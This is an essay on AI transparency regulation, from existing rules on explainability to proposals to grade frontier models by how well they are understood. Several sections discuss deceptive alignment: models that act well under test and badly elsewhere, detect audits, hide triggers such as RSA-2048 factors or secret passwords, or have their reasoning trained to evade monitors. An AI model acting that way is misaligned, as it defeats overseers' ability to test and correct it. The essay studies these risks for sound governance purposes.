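| Opaque and still learning | 12 | 90 | 65 | 76.5 (45%) | II |

Opacity can therefore move a borderline system up a level, but it can't do much on its own. The algorithm questions account for at most 9% of the points, so an opaque system with little else against it stays at Level I. Good mitigation can also cancel the effect. For any system with 100 or more risk points, the reduction is worth at least 15 points, which is as much as all the algorithm questions together. (Some of the mitigation points are themselves for transparency, such as keeping audit trails and having the system produce reasons for its decisions.)

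A weakness of the Canadian approach is that departments answer the questions about their own systems. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an older version of the questionnaire, covers a program that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits by whether the benefit is likely to rise, fall or stay the same. The program is a random forest, a type of model that is hard to interpret. The department answered "no" when asked whether it would be difficult to explain, so the system received no points for that question. The department also answered "no" when asked whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions when required. Both answers could be true if the department meant that the general method is easy to describe, but a person whose benefit stays the same would want to know the reasons in their own case. The system was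 rated Level I, which requires no peer review and allows decisions without direct human involvement.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they don't know an answer. This is the wrong default for a question about how well people understand an algorithm, because not knowing the answer is a sign that the algorithm is opaque.

### Medical advice that a doctor can check

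In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on how transparent it is. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some "clinical decision support" software from the definition of a device. The excluded software doesn't have to meet the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements for devices, which can include clearance or approval before sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version is dated 29 January 2026.

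Software must meet four criteria to avoid being classed as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, so software that advises patients directly remains a device. Finally, it must be transparent enough for the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations and rely mainly on their own judgment.

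Two of the FDA's examples are almost the same apart from this criterion. In one, software searches a database of clinical studies to rank approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and the studies that best match the patient, and the FDA doesn't classify it as a device. In the other, software ranks approved depression treatments in a similar way but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. The FDA classifies this software as a device, although its recommendations might be just as good.

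The FDA applies the same reasoning to a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The program fails the criterion because the doctor can't see which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the suggestion. The criterion doesn't rule out machine learning, since a developer can describe the method and its validation in plain language. The criterion is closer to auditability than to interpretability, although the FDA says it helps if the doctor can see how the logic applied to the patient.

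Transparency also depends on how much time the reader has. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion because the professional probably won't have time to check the basis of the advice. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, which grows under time pressure. This is partly why a sepsis alarm counts as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the January revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from another criterion to this one but still didn't define "time critical".

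The FDA presented the revision as deregulation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the FDA commissioner as saying that the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and notes that the agency did not seek public comment. The FDA can interpret the review criterion more or less generously but can't drop it, because Congress wrote it into the statute.

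### Algorithms that rewrite their own rules

France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018) considered a legal provision that let public authorities make decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. The challengers argued that a self-learning algorithm could change its own rules, so officials would no longer know which rules they had applied. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the provision but described strict limits on it.

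A person affected by such a decision can ask for the algorithm's main features. The first limit is that the authority may not base a decision on the algorithm alone if it can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret. The Council also held that the authority must keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

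The French ban on algorithms that revise their own rules doesn't cover a neural network that stays fixed after training. But the authority using the network would still have to give a detailed explanation, which may be impossible if the network is large. Depending on how much detail courts demand, the French rule could exclude many more systems than self-learning ones. It restricts only decisions that rest entirely on an algorithm, so an official can still use an opaque algorithm if they also examine the case.

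In *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the screening of air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. EU law allows authorities to compare passengers' booking records with "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review", as quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. The Court added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which would deprive that person of the right to an effective remedy in court, guaranteed by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also raised the difficulty of challenging discrimination by an algorithm, according to a commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023).

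It is unclear how much machine learning the judgment allows. Another commentary (Verfassungsblog, 2023) finds the passage ambiguous and reads it as letting machine learning help set the criteria only under very strict conditions. A third (Verfassungsblog, 2023) considers the exact scope debatable but the demand for meaningful human intervention clear. The narrowest reading would allow a model that learns from past data, provided that people review its criteria and fix them in advance. But the Court's concern about opacity applies to that model too, because a passenger can't easily challenge a fixed criterion that nobody can explain.

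### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires transparency from systems that are already classed as high-risk because of their use. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examined a draft of the Act that required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output". "Users" here means the organisations that run the system, such as a bank, not the people it makes decisions about. The adopted article still requires sufficient transparency.

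Lawyers can read this standard in two ways. On a strict reading, an organisation must be able to trace how the system turned its input into its output. Bordt and colleagues observe that this would exclude "black-box" models, including deep neural networks, from high-risk uses, and they worry that it could needlessly hold back innovation in areas such as healthcare. On a looser reading, good documentation and instructions are enough. Bordt and colleagues favour something closer to this reading, partly because the draft's preamble called for transparency only to a "certain degree" and mentioned documentation as the means. In their view, the draft arguably created no duty to explain in the sense computer scientists use.

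These readings differ on whether Article 13 only imposes a duty or also excludes some systems. If a system must be traceable to be lawful in a high-risk area, opaque systems are excluded from that area, much as they are under the French rule. If documentation is enough, almost any system can comply. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so courts may not settle the question for some time.

### Whether the reasoning extends to catastrophic harm

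The rules in Canada, the United States, France and the EU exist for similar reasons. People should be able to contest a decision that affects them, a competent person should be able to review it, and some human or institution should remain responsible for it. All of this is harder if nobody knows why the system produced its result.

Contestability offers little protection against catastrophes. Someone wrongly refused a benefit can appeal and be paid what they are owed, but the victims of an engineered pandemic have no decision to appeal, and no court could undo the harm. In cases of misuse, the person who receives the system's output, such as a criminal who gets working attack code from a model, also has no reason to contest it.

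Review is more useful because it can take place before the harm. An engineer who approves an AI agent's planned changes to a power grid's software, like a doctor who checks a suggested treatment, needs to know the basis of the proposal. A good check makes it more likely that a harmful attempt is stopped. But if an agent takes thousands of actions an hour, nobody has time to review them. The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions suggests that such an agent belongs under the stricter rules, even if it explains every action perfectly.

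The idea of responsibility, and especially the French requirement to keep control of changes, applies most directly to loss of control. A system that rewrites its own rules may no longer behave like the version that people tested and approved, whether it handles benefit claims or runs a research laboratory. But self-revision is too narrow a trigger for regulation, because it would miss a model that stays fixed after release, even if its developers had no idea why it behaved as it did.

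American legislators also seem not to trust transparency alone when the harm could be grave. Even when software meets all four criteria and a doctor can check its advice, the health secretary can classify it as a device again after finding, following public notice and comment, that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The consequence of failing the American test may be a better model for frontier AI than the reasons behind the test. The FDA can ask for evidence that opaque software is safe and effective, since the doctor can't judge this, but the software isn't banned. This partly answers the complaint that finding a system opaque leaves regulators without guidance on what to do next. But the FDA knows what evidence to ask for because medical software has a stated purpose, and the main danger is bad advice about a particular condition. A general-purpose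 model has no such purpose, so a regulator would first have to work out what harms the model could cause, which requires knowing its capabilities.

### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt and colleagues raise a more basic objection to laws that rely on explanations. They distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and recipient have opposing interests. A developer debugging its own model wants a true explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan and may face a discrimination claim wants one that is hard to challenge.

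Their target is the *post-hoc* explanation, which a separate algorithm produces after an opaque model has made its decision. One common method looks for a small change to a person's details that would have led to a different decision, and produces an explanation such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". But many such changes usually exist.

As an invented example, suppose that a bank grants a loan if

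$$\text{income} - 0.5 \times \text{debt} - \text{district penalty} \ge 25$$

with money in thousands and a penalty of 6 for people who live in one particular district. An applicant from that district with an income of 35 and debts of 10 scores 24 and is refused. The bank could truthfully say that an extra 1,000 of income would have been enough. It could also truthfully say that 2,000 less debt would have been enough, or that the same person would have got the loan in another district. The last explanation might support a claim of discrimination, so the bank has every reason to give one of the others. Choosing the "smallest" change doesn't settle the matter, because no neutral scale compares a change in income with a change of address. Real models use dozens or hundreds of details about each person, which gives the bank far more explanations to choose from.

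Bordt and colleagues argue that outsiders can't reliably detect this kind of selection. At best, an examiner can check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and all three explanations in the example are. An examiner with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the model directly, for instance by submitting the same application from different districts. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a legislature that wants to leave operators of black-box models no discretion must ban those models and require ones that people can understand from the start.

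The objection is strong against any trigger that a developer could avoid by supplying its own post-hoc explanations. A frontier developer facing stricter duties for an opaque model would be in the same position as the bank. The Canadian questionnaire has a simpler version of this problem, because the department that wants to use a system also declares whether it is hard to explain.

One reply is that a law can require information that is harder to select to the operator's advantage. The FDA's criterion covers study reports, the source of the data and the results of validation, which a sceptical doctor can compare with other evidence. Medicine is also a fairly cooperative setting, as Bordt and colleagues accept, although a company that wants to avoid device status has reason to make its software look easy to review. In France, an authority that receives an appeal must decide it without relying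 on the algorithm alone, and a judge can order it to disclose the algorithm's features. These safeguards reduce how much depends on an explanation, which may still be misleading.

Developers can game capability tests too, but a regulator can rerun them with more effort. Generating a new post-hoc explanation helps less, because the regulator may get another of the many explanations that fit. A transparency trigger would need something outsiders can check, such as whether an explanation predicts what the model does in new cases.

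## Proposals to grade frontier models by how well they are understood

The rules on explanation in Canada, the United States, France and the EU protect one person at a time, and none of them sorts frontier models. Several researchers think that decisions about frontier models should depend on understanding too. The strongest version of their case has four premises:

1. A test supports a claim about untested situations only if a theory connects the two.
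2. Deep learning, the technique behind current frontier models, has no such theory.
3. A capable enough model could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.
4. Outsiders can judge how well a developer understands its model.

If all four premises are true, a model can pass every test and still be dangerous, so its developer should have to show why it expects the model to behave well. The premises come from different people, some of whom don't want a transparency trigger, at least for now.

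### Why crash tests work

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue for the first two premises by comparing AI with cars and drugs. American safety rules mostly require crash tests at 35 miles (56 kilometres) per hour, but regulators also draw conclusions about slower crashes. Newton's second law lets them do this:

$$F = m \times a$$

The force on a car equals its mass times its deceleration. A 1,500-kilogram car that stops in a tenth of a second experiences an average force of about 208,000 newtons when stopping from 50 kilometres per hour, and 125,000 newtons from 30. A car that protects its passengers from the larger force should also protect them from the smaller one.

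Drug trials rely on similar inferences. Doctors often calculate a dose by multiplying a patient's weight by an amount per kilogram, so a trial with patients of many weights gives information about future patients of similar weight. The causal theory behind these inferences doesn't have to be complete. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs sometimes have side effects for unknown reasons, and claim only that regulators use the best theory available at the time.

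Deep learning has nothing comparable. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the data, and the model can learn any pattern that improves the fit, including an accidental one. Stanovsky and colleagues cite models that answered "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a", and others that identified every sports photograph as tennis.

The main example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with six requests. The three dangerous ones all contain the word "help", such as a request for help building a bomb. The three safe ones, about a tent, a school play and a chocolate cake, don't. A toy that refuses whenever it detects "help" scores six out of six, but it would still answer a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb". More test questions would expose this rule, but other faulty rules would still pass the longer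 test. Developers also tend to adjust a model until it passes, which favours models that happen to suit the test.

A mathematical proof could cover every input, but Stanovsky and colleagues report that even verifying that a language model always starts sentences with a capital letter is NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving NP-complete problems.

Stanovsky and colleagues are concerned with malfunctions, and they dispute the claim that a model is safe because it did well on tests. Their argument doesn't apply to tests that show a model can do something dangerous.

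They think regulators should look only at how a model is used, rather than grade it by how well people understand it, because all deep-learning models lack a causal theory. In areas such as medical devices and border control, a human would have to approve what the model proposes, however good its test results. Games and spam filters would carry warning labels. A transparency criterion based on their argument would therefore put a spam filter and a frontier model in the same class. To be useful, a grade would have to count partial understanding.

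### Drugs with an unknown mechanism

One objection to these proposals is that regulators approve drugs without knowing how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still debate its mechanism. If a good trial is enough to approve lithium, good testing might be enough to approve a language model.

Stanovsky and colleagues reply that medicine at least has a causal theory to correct after a failure, whereas deep learning has none. When a drug causes unexpected harm, scientists revise their account of the causes and regulators revise the rules. After thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, the FDA introduced stricter safety tests and required proof of both safety and efficacy.

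This reply is partly convincing. Even when nobody knows a drug's mechanism, biology suggests that age, weight and pregnancy may matter, so researchers know which patients to study. But Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they claim that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. Trials also depend on sampling, which works for AI as well. Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 3,000 conversations drawn at random from real use. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

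$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

so the tester can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This calculation needs no theory of how the chatbot works.

It works only if future conversations resemble past ones, and it doesn't protect against a person who searches for the one prompt that gets a harmful answer. At a million conversations a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean almost 1,000 harmful answers daily. A regulator would have to decide whether that is acceptable, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

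The comparison with drugs fails more seriously if the model can recognise a test. Lithium has the same effect on the body whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a model might behave differently when it detects a test.

### Models that deceive their testers

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger (2023) bases his proposal on this possibility. Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, worries about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model has goals its developers would reject but acts as they wish during training and testing. Such a model may be very good at avoiding detection by evaluators who test its behaviour. He thinks preventing deception from arising could be easier than detecting it, because prevention doesn't necessarily require outwitting a deceptive model.

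He also fears a weak standard could become permanent. If governments treated passing external behavioural tests as proof of safety, companies would have little reason to do the harder work of making sure their models weren't deceptive.

Hubinger proposes examining the developer as well as the model. In an *understanding-based evaluation*, the developer must show that it understands what sort of model it has and why training produced it. The evaluator judges the developer's reasons for expecting the model to behave well, instead of just observing more good behaviour.

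He would keep capability tests because he thinks they are harder for a model to fool. Evaluators can fine-tune a model (train it further) on a task such as finding software flaws. If the model is holding back, it will score badly, and the training will push it towards full effort unless it is sophisticated enough to manipulate its own training. This doesn't work on a model that fakes good intentions, because it already behaves as the evaluators want and training has nothing to correct. His follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), makes the same distinction between testing capability and testing alignment.

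Hubinger would also make the understanding requirement stricter as ability grows. If $C$ is a model's measured capability and $U$ is how well its developer has shown that it understands the model, the model passes if

$$U \ge r(C)$$

where the required level $r$ rises with $C$. The opaque spam filter would pass, because a system with so little ability needs little understanding. This solves the problem of putting all deep-learning models in the same class, but it makes the proposal dependent on capability tests. Without a value for $C$, a regulator couldn't say how much understanding to require.

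The value of $U$ is even harder to obtain. Hubinger admits it is very unclear what proof of understanding would look like, and that there may be no model that anyone understands well enough to catch its dangerous failures. He says a good measure shouldn't favour a particular research method, such as studying a model's internals. It should require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and it should test the worst case, since good average results on familiar inputs would have the same weakness as behavioural tests.

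He finds fault with the existing candidates. In *causal scrubbing*, researchers test an explanation of a model's behaviour by scrambling the parts of the computation that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. An explanation that treats every part as relevant would pass trivially. In an *auditing game*, one team hides a flaw in a model and another looks for it. The game tests the investigators' tools but doesn't show how well a developer understands its own model.

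In comments on his proposal, Hubinger adds two ideas. A developer could show that it can remove a specific behaviour just by taking data out of the training set, which would require knowing what the model learned from that data. Alternatively, regulators could require companies to explain, after each failure, exactly why it occurred. The second idea resembles air accident investigations and would be the easiest to write into law, but it only works while failures are small enough to recover from.

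### An exam in predicting the model

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proposed a more precise test in 2023. A language model produces text one token at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. In Turner's exam, the government gives the developer hundreds of varied prompts it hasn't seen, and the developer has to predict the model's next-token probabilities without running the model. The developer can use other AI systems to help only if it can predict them equally well.

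The developer passes if its average error stays within a fixed tolerance. One way to calculate the error is

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\ln p_i - \ln q_i\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasts, $q_i$ is a forecast and $p_i$ is the probability that the model actually gives. Logarithms make the error depend on the ratio between the two, so a forecast of 2% for a true 1% is as bad as a forecast of 40% for a true 20%.

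The table shows an invented exam with three prompts, one token for each, and a tolerance of 0.5.

| Prompt | Token | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two plus two equals" | "four" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "The road closed because of" | "flooding" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| "To get past the alarm, first" | "disconnect" | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The average error is about 0.40, so the developer passes, even though its forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.5 on the only prompt that might matter for safety. Turner suggested giving important prompts more weight. If the last prompt counts double, the average rises to 0.53 and the developer fails.

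Turner liked the incentives the exam would create. Companies would benefit from making their models predictable and from learning to predict them, and a small update to a well-understood model would be easy to approve. But he recognised that the exam might be too hard. He thought passing it for even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters would probably take serious effort, and frontier models are vastly larger.

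Hubinger objects to tests of this kind because good predictions on ordinary prompts may not carry over to the dangerous case. Somebody who knows a lot about text on the internet could predict much of what a language model writes without knowing whether it would act against its operators. Testers may also be unable to create the dangerous case. A model might, for example, wait to act against its operators until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody has factorised it. No tester could include those factors in a prompt.

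Turner replied that very precise forecasts would require at least an implicit understanding of how the model works internally, and he doubted that a model like the RSA-2048 example would arise in practice. Hubinger answered that such a guess isn't enough to certify a model as safe. Turner accepted this and in June 2023 reduced the exam from a sufficient condition for deployment to one test among several. A commenter pointed out that a developer could cheat by training its model to give simple, predictable answers unless the prompt began with a secret password, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests.

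In March 2024 Turner withdrew his endorsement altogether. He no longer believed that deceptive alignment would arise from pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text), so he no longer considered pretraining large models inherently dangerous. He had not changed his mind about whether the exam measures understanding, so people who still worry about deceptive alignment can still see some value in it, but they also have to answer Hubinger's objection.

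GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* describes an easier version. A team sees the results of some evaluations of a model and then predicts the results of others. If the predictions are poor, the developer learns not to put much trust in its evaluations and may need to investigate further. This is a more modest goal than certifying safety and seems achievable with existing methods.

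### A brain scan for models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that many of AI's risks result from its opacity. He says researchers can't rule out that a model is deceptive by talking to it, and compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He makes a similar argument about misuse. Companies can currently find the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards only by trial and error, but if they could see what the model knows and how its safeguards work, they might be able to block such prompts systematically.

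Amodei hopes for a kind of brain scan for AI models that would be highly likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses in safeguards and other problems. He expects such scans to become key to how companies test and deploy their most capable models, so his plan, like Hubinger's, links understanding of a model to its capability. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei bet that a dependable scan would exist within five to ten years, but feared that very powerful AI would arrive first.

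The gap was large when he wrote. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million *features*, patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts people can recognise, in a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. (Some teams had also used interpretability tools to find a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model.)

Although Amodei is a prominent supporter of interpretability, he opposed making such scans mandatory at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do. He preferred to require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, which is a duty to disclose rather than a transparency trigger.

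His reason still largely holds. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says it is largely unresolved whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms, even for models whose internals are public. A regulator would need this kind of claim to put a powerful model in a more lightly regulated class.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, suggest that regulators and researchers should grade the explanations first. They propose five tiers for interpretation methods, each requiring stronger evidence than the last. At the lowest tier, a method must give faithful and useful explanations of a system that itself performs well. Independent experts then review its output. Its explanations must also stay stable when the input changes slightly, and the method must work on dozens of varied tasks. At the top tier,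 the method leads to a new prediction that an experiment confirms.

Sanchez and Yu's exemplar is a method based on random forests that looks for combinations of genes involved in a heart disease. Biologists reviewed its findings without knowing which combinations the method had ranked highly and which were random. Such blind review would help with self-serving explanations, because it would reveal when someone had told a plausible story about a random combination. But Sanchez and Yu find that some methods for language models have difficulty meeting the requirements of particular tiers. A high grade for a method also wouldn't show that anyone had used it to understand a whole frontier model.

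### Examining the people who build the model

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose the closest recent successor to Hubinger's idea. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and fear that staff increasingly approve work they don't understand. As far as they know, no published scheme for overseeing frontier AI makes continued development depend on proof that the people responsible understand what they are building.

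In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts select a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models. They question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, like the oral defence of a thesis. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one person must show that they understood it when the company approved the work.

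The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until it fixes the problem. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. The company can appeal to a review board.

Auditors would check only a sample of the work. If a fraction $f$ of all contributions would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

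$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

A 99% chance of detection takes 17 audits if $f = 25\%$ and 90 if $f = 5\%$. The method can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with few audits, but it could easily miss one very important component that is badly understood, unless auditors also choose some of the work they check by its importance or by warning signs.

The proposal is practical partly because it requires less than Hubinger does. Bodkin and colleagues require deep understanding of a contribution's design, code and process, and good familiarity with its results. They don't expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what is normal in the industry. A team could know every step of its training process, easily pass the audit, and still not know whether the model is deceptive. Comprehension audits might prevent understanding from getting worse as AI does more of the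 research, but they don't provide the missing theory of what causes a model's behaviour.

### Readable reasoning as a grade

A regulator could instead rely on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this reasoning gives developers a rare opportunity to notice bad intentions. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

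Part of the argument depends on the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token. For longer chains of reasoning, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory. If the worst harms require long planning, some of that planning must pass through text that a monitor can read. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning but don't have to.

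Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and use the scores in decisions about training and deployment. For example, a company might reconsider a new design whose reasoning nobody can read, or go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability gets worse during training. It might also accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a training method that greatly improves the model's behaviour. They treat monitorability as one consideration among several, alongside capability and propensity, and don't propose a minimum score or a law.

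A legal trigger based on monitorability would cover a case that capability thresholds miss. If a developer switched to a design that reasons in internal numbers instead of words, its model could become much harder to oversee without scoring any higher on capability tests.

The trigger could also make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence of its behaviour. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend showing the reasoning to users, because this might pressure developers to train it to look safe, and such training can hide misbehaviour from a monitor. A law that gave lighter duties to models with clean, readable reasoning would probably create similar pressure.

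No one knows what score would be high enough, either. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have another AI model rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored well, so a trigger based on this measure alone might have put them in a more lightly regulated class. But the measure shows how readable a model's reasoning is by default, and Emmons and colleagues warn that it can't replace tests against models that deliberately try to evade a monitor.

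### Auditors' access as a grade

Access for auditors is the easiest form of transparency for a legislature to require. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access by what each lets auditors do.

| Access | What auditors can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and study the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see limited internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs |
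| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the system, including fine-tuning, but not copy it |
| White-box | Do all of this with full access to the system itself |
| Outside-the-box | Examine code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the others, and an auditor could have it with or without access to the model's internals.

Auditors with only black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. A developer that knows the tests could also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internals to search for harmful inputs more efficiently. They can also fine-tune the model to reveal dormant abilities, so greater access also improves capability tests. Casper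 and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny requires more access, and that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box access, which it treats as the necessary minimum. Auditors can repeatedly query a model of any design and see what it does. But the claim that the results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice is too strong if a model can recognise an audit and change its behaviour.

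In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels based on auditors' access. They recommend Level 1, which matches current best practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. They also recommend that audit results at any level expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a change to the model.

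These levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe or well understood the model is. A regulator could still use them as a transparency criterion, with stricter duties for any powerful model that outsiders have checked only at a low level. Developers could meet this criterion by opening their files and systems, whereas they can't make a neural network understandable just by deciding to. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have already committed to admitting embedded outside auditors. But if nobody understands a model, auditors with full access may be as puzzled by it as its developers are, so a high grade for access would not show that anyone could predict what the model will do.

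## The case for judging neither the model's ability nor its openness

A third group of proposals would judge neither a model's ability nor how well people understand it. Some would have regulators authorise one use of a system at a time, such as detecting disease in eye scans at a hospital. Others would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, regardless of what any one model can do. Supporters of these proposals think a system's safety depends heavily on the people and institutions around it, which a test of the model alone would miss.

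### The open-box fallacy

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that studying a model's internals is useful, because it can reveal faults that tests miss or show that a model gets the right answers by relying on an accidental pattern. The paper calls this the open-box *principle*. The *fallacy* is to let such evidence decide whether anyone may use the system.

They argue that evidence about internals is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently. A hospital can compare a system's diagnoses with later biopsies without knowing how the system reached them. Evidence about internals is also insufficient, because a hospital could use a perfectly readable system on the wrong patients, with nobody watching for errors. Finding a problem inside a model doesn't guarantee a fix either. In one clinical study they cite, hazards showed up far more reliably in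 a model's internals than in its answers.

Their other main argument is that a model can do well at one task and badly at a similar-looking one, so no single verdict applies to all its uses. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' productivity and quality on many tasks, but on one complex managerial problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. The experiment measured people working with AI, so part of the drop may reflect misplaced trust in its answers. The result is good evidence against licensing a model for every use just because it did well in general tests, but weaker evidence against a capability threshold for a specific danger, since a criminal may need the model to be good at only one thing.

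Konrad and colleagues also concede that internal evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal, and that it is plausibly the most direct signal of hidden, deceptive goals. Hubinger proposed understanding-based evaluations to address this danger, so the two sides disagree less about it than the word "fallacy" suggests. *Position* (2026) makes the stronger argument that behavioural tests can't verify the safety claims that governance now requires. But it proposes adding internal evidence to voluntary testing arrangements before making it a legal requirement.

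### Six components, and the weakest decides

Konrad and colleagues would replace the requirement for an explanation with *Verification Coverage*, a set of six conditions that each deployment must meet to go ahead. They have in mind uses that affect people's health, livelihood or liberty, so the area of use still triggers regulation, as in the EU's high-risk tier.

The table applies the conditions to a readable loan scorecard and to an opaque neural network that detects one disease in eye scans. The details are invented. A 1 means the condition is present and well documented, and a 0 means it isn't.

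| Component | Condition | Loan scorecard | Opaque diagnostic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Real use stays within the approved purpose | 1 (personal loans only) | 1 (adult patients, one disease) |
| Verifier strength | Someone can check the outputs | 1 (repayment records) | 1 (trial against specialists) |
| Monitoring maturity | A sound plan detects failures and changes over time | 0 (no checks since launch) | 1 (specialists recheck a monthly sample) |
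| Accountability clarity | A named party is responsible | 1 (the bank) | 1 (the hospital) |
| Contestability | People affected can get reasons and appeal | 1 (reasons and a review) | 1 (findings and a second opinion) |
| Revocation readiness | Set events lead to withdrawal | 0 (none) | 1 (a limit on missed cases) |

If $v_i(d)$ is the score of deployment $d$ on component $i$, the overall result is

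$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

Under the minimum rule, the scorecard gets 0 and the diagnostic system gets 1. The bank can't make up for missing checks with an excellent appeals process. An average would give the scorecard 0.67 and hide that nobody would notice if it stopped working. Passing doesn't oblige the regulator to approve the use. In fields where nobody can check the outputs, a system may only advise a named person who remains responsible.

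Many real diagnostic systems would probably fail. Konrad and colleagues rate monitoring as the weakest part of existing rules in both credit and medicine. They cite a review of 692 FDA-approved AI devices, which found a prospective study for surveillance after release in the documents for only 62 (9.0%). Some makers may have had plans that the documents left out. The FDA has since written, in 2025 draft guidance quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan".

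The record of these devices so far is fairly reassuring. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of the devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than those for comparable devices without AI, though weak monitoring would also produce low numbers.

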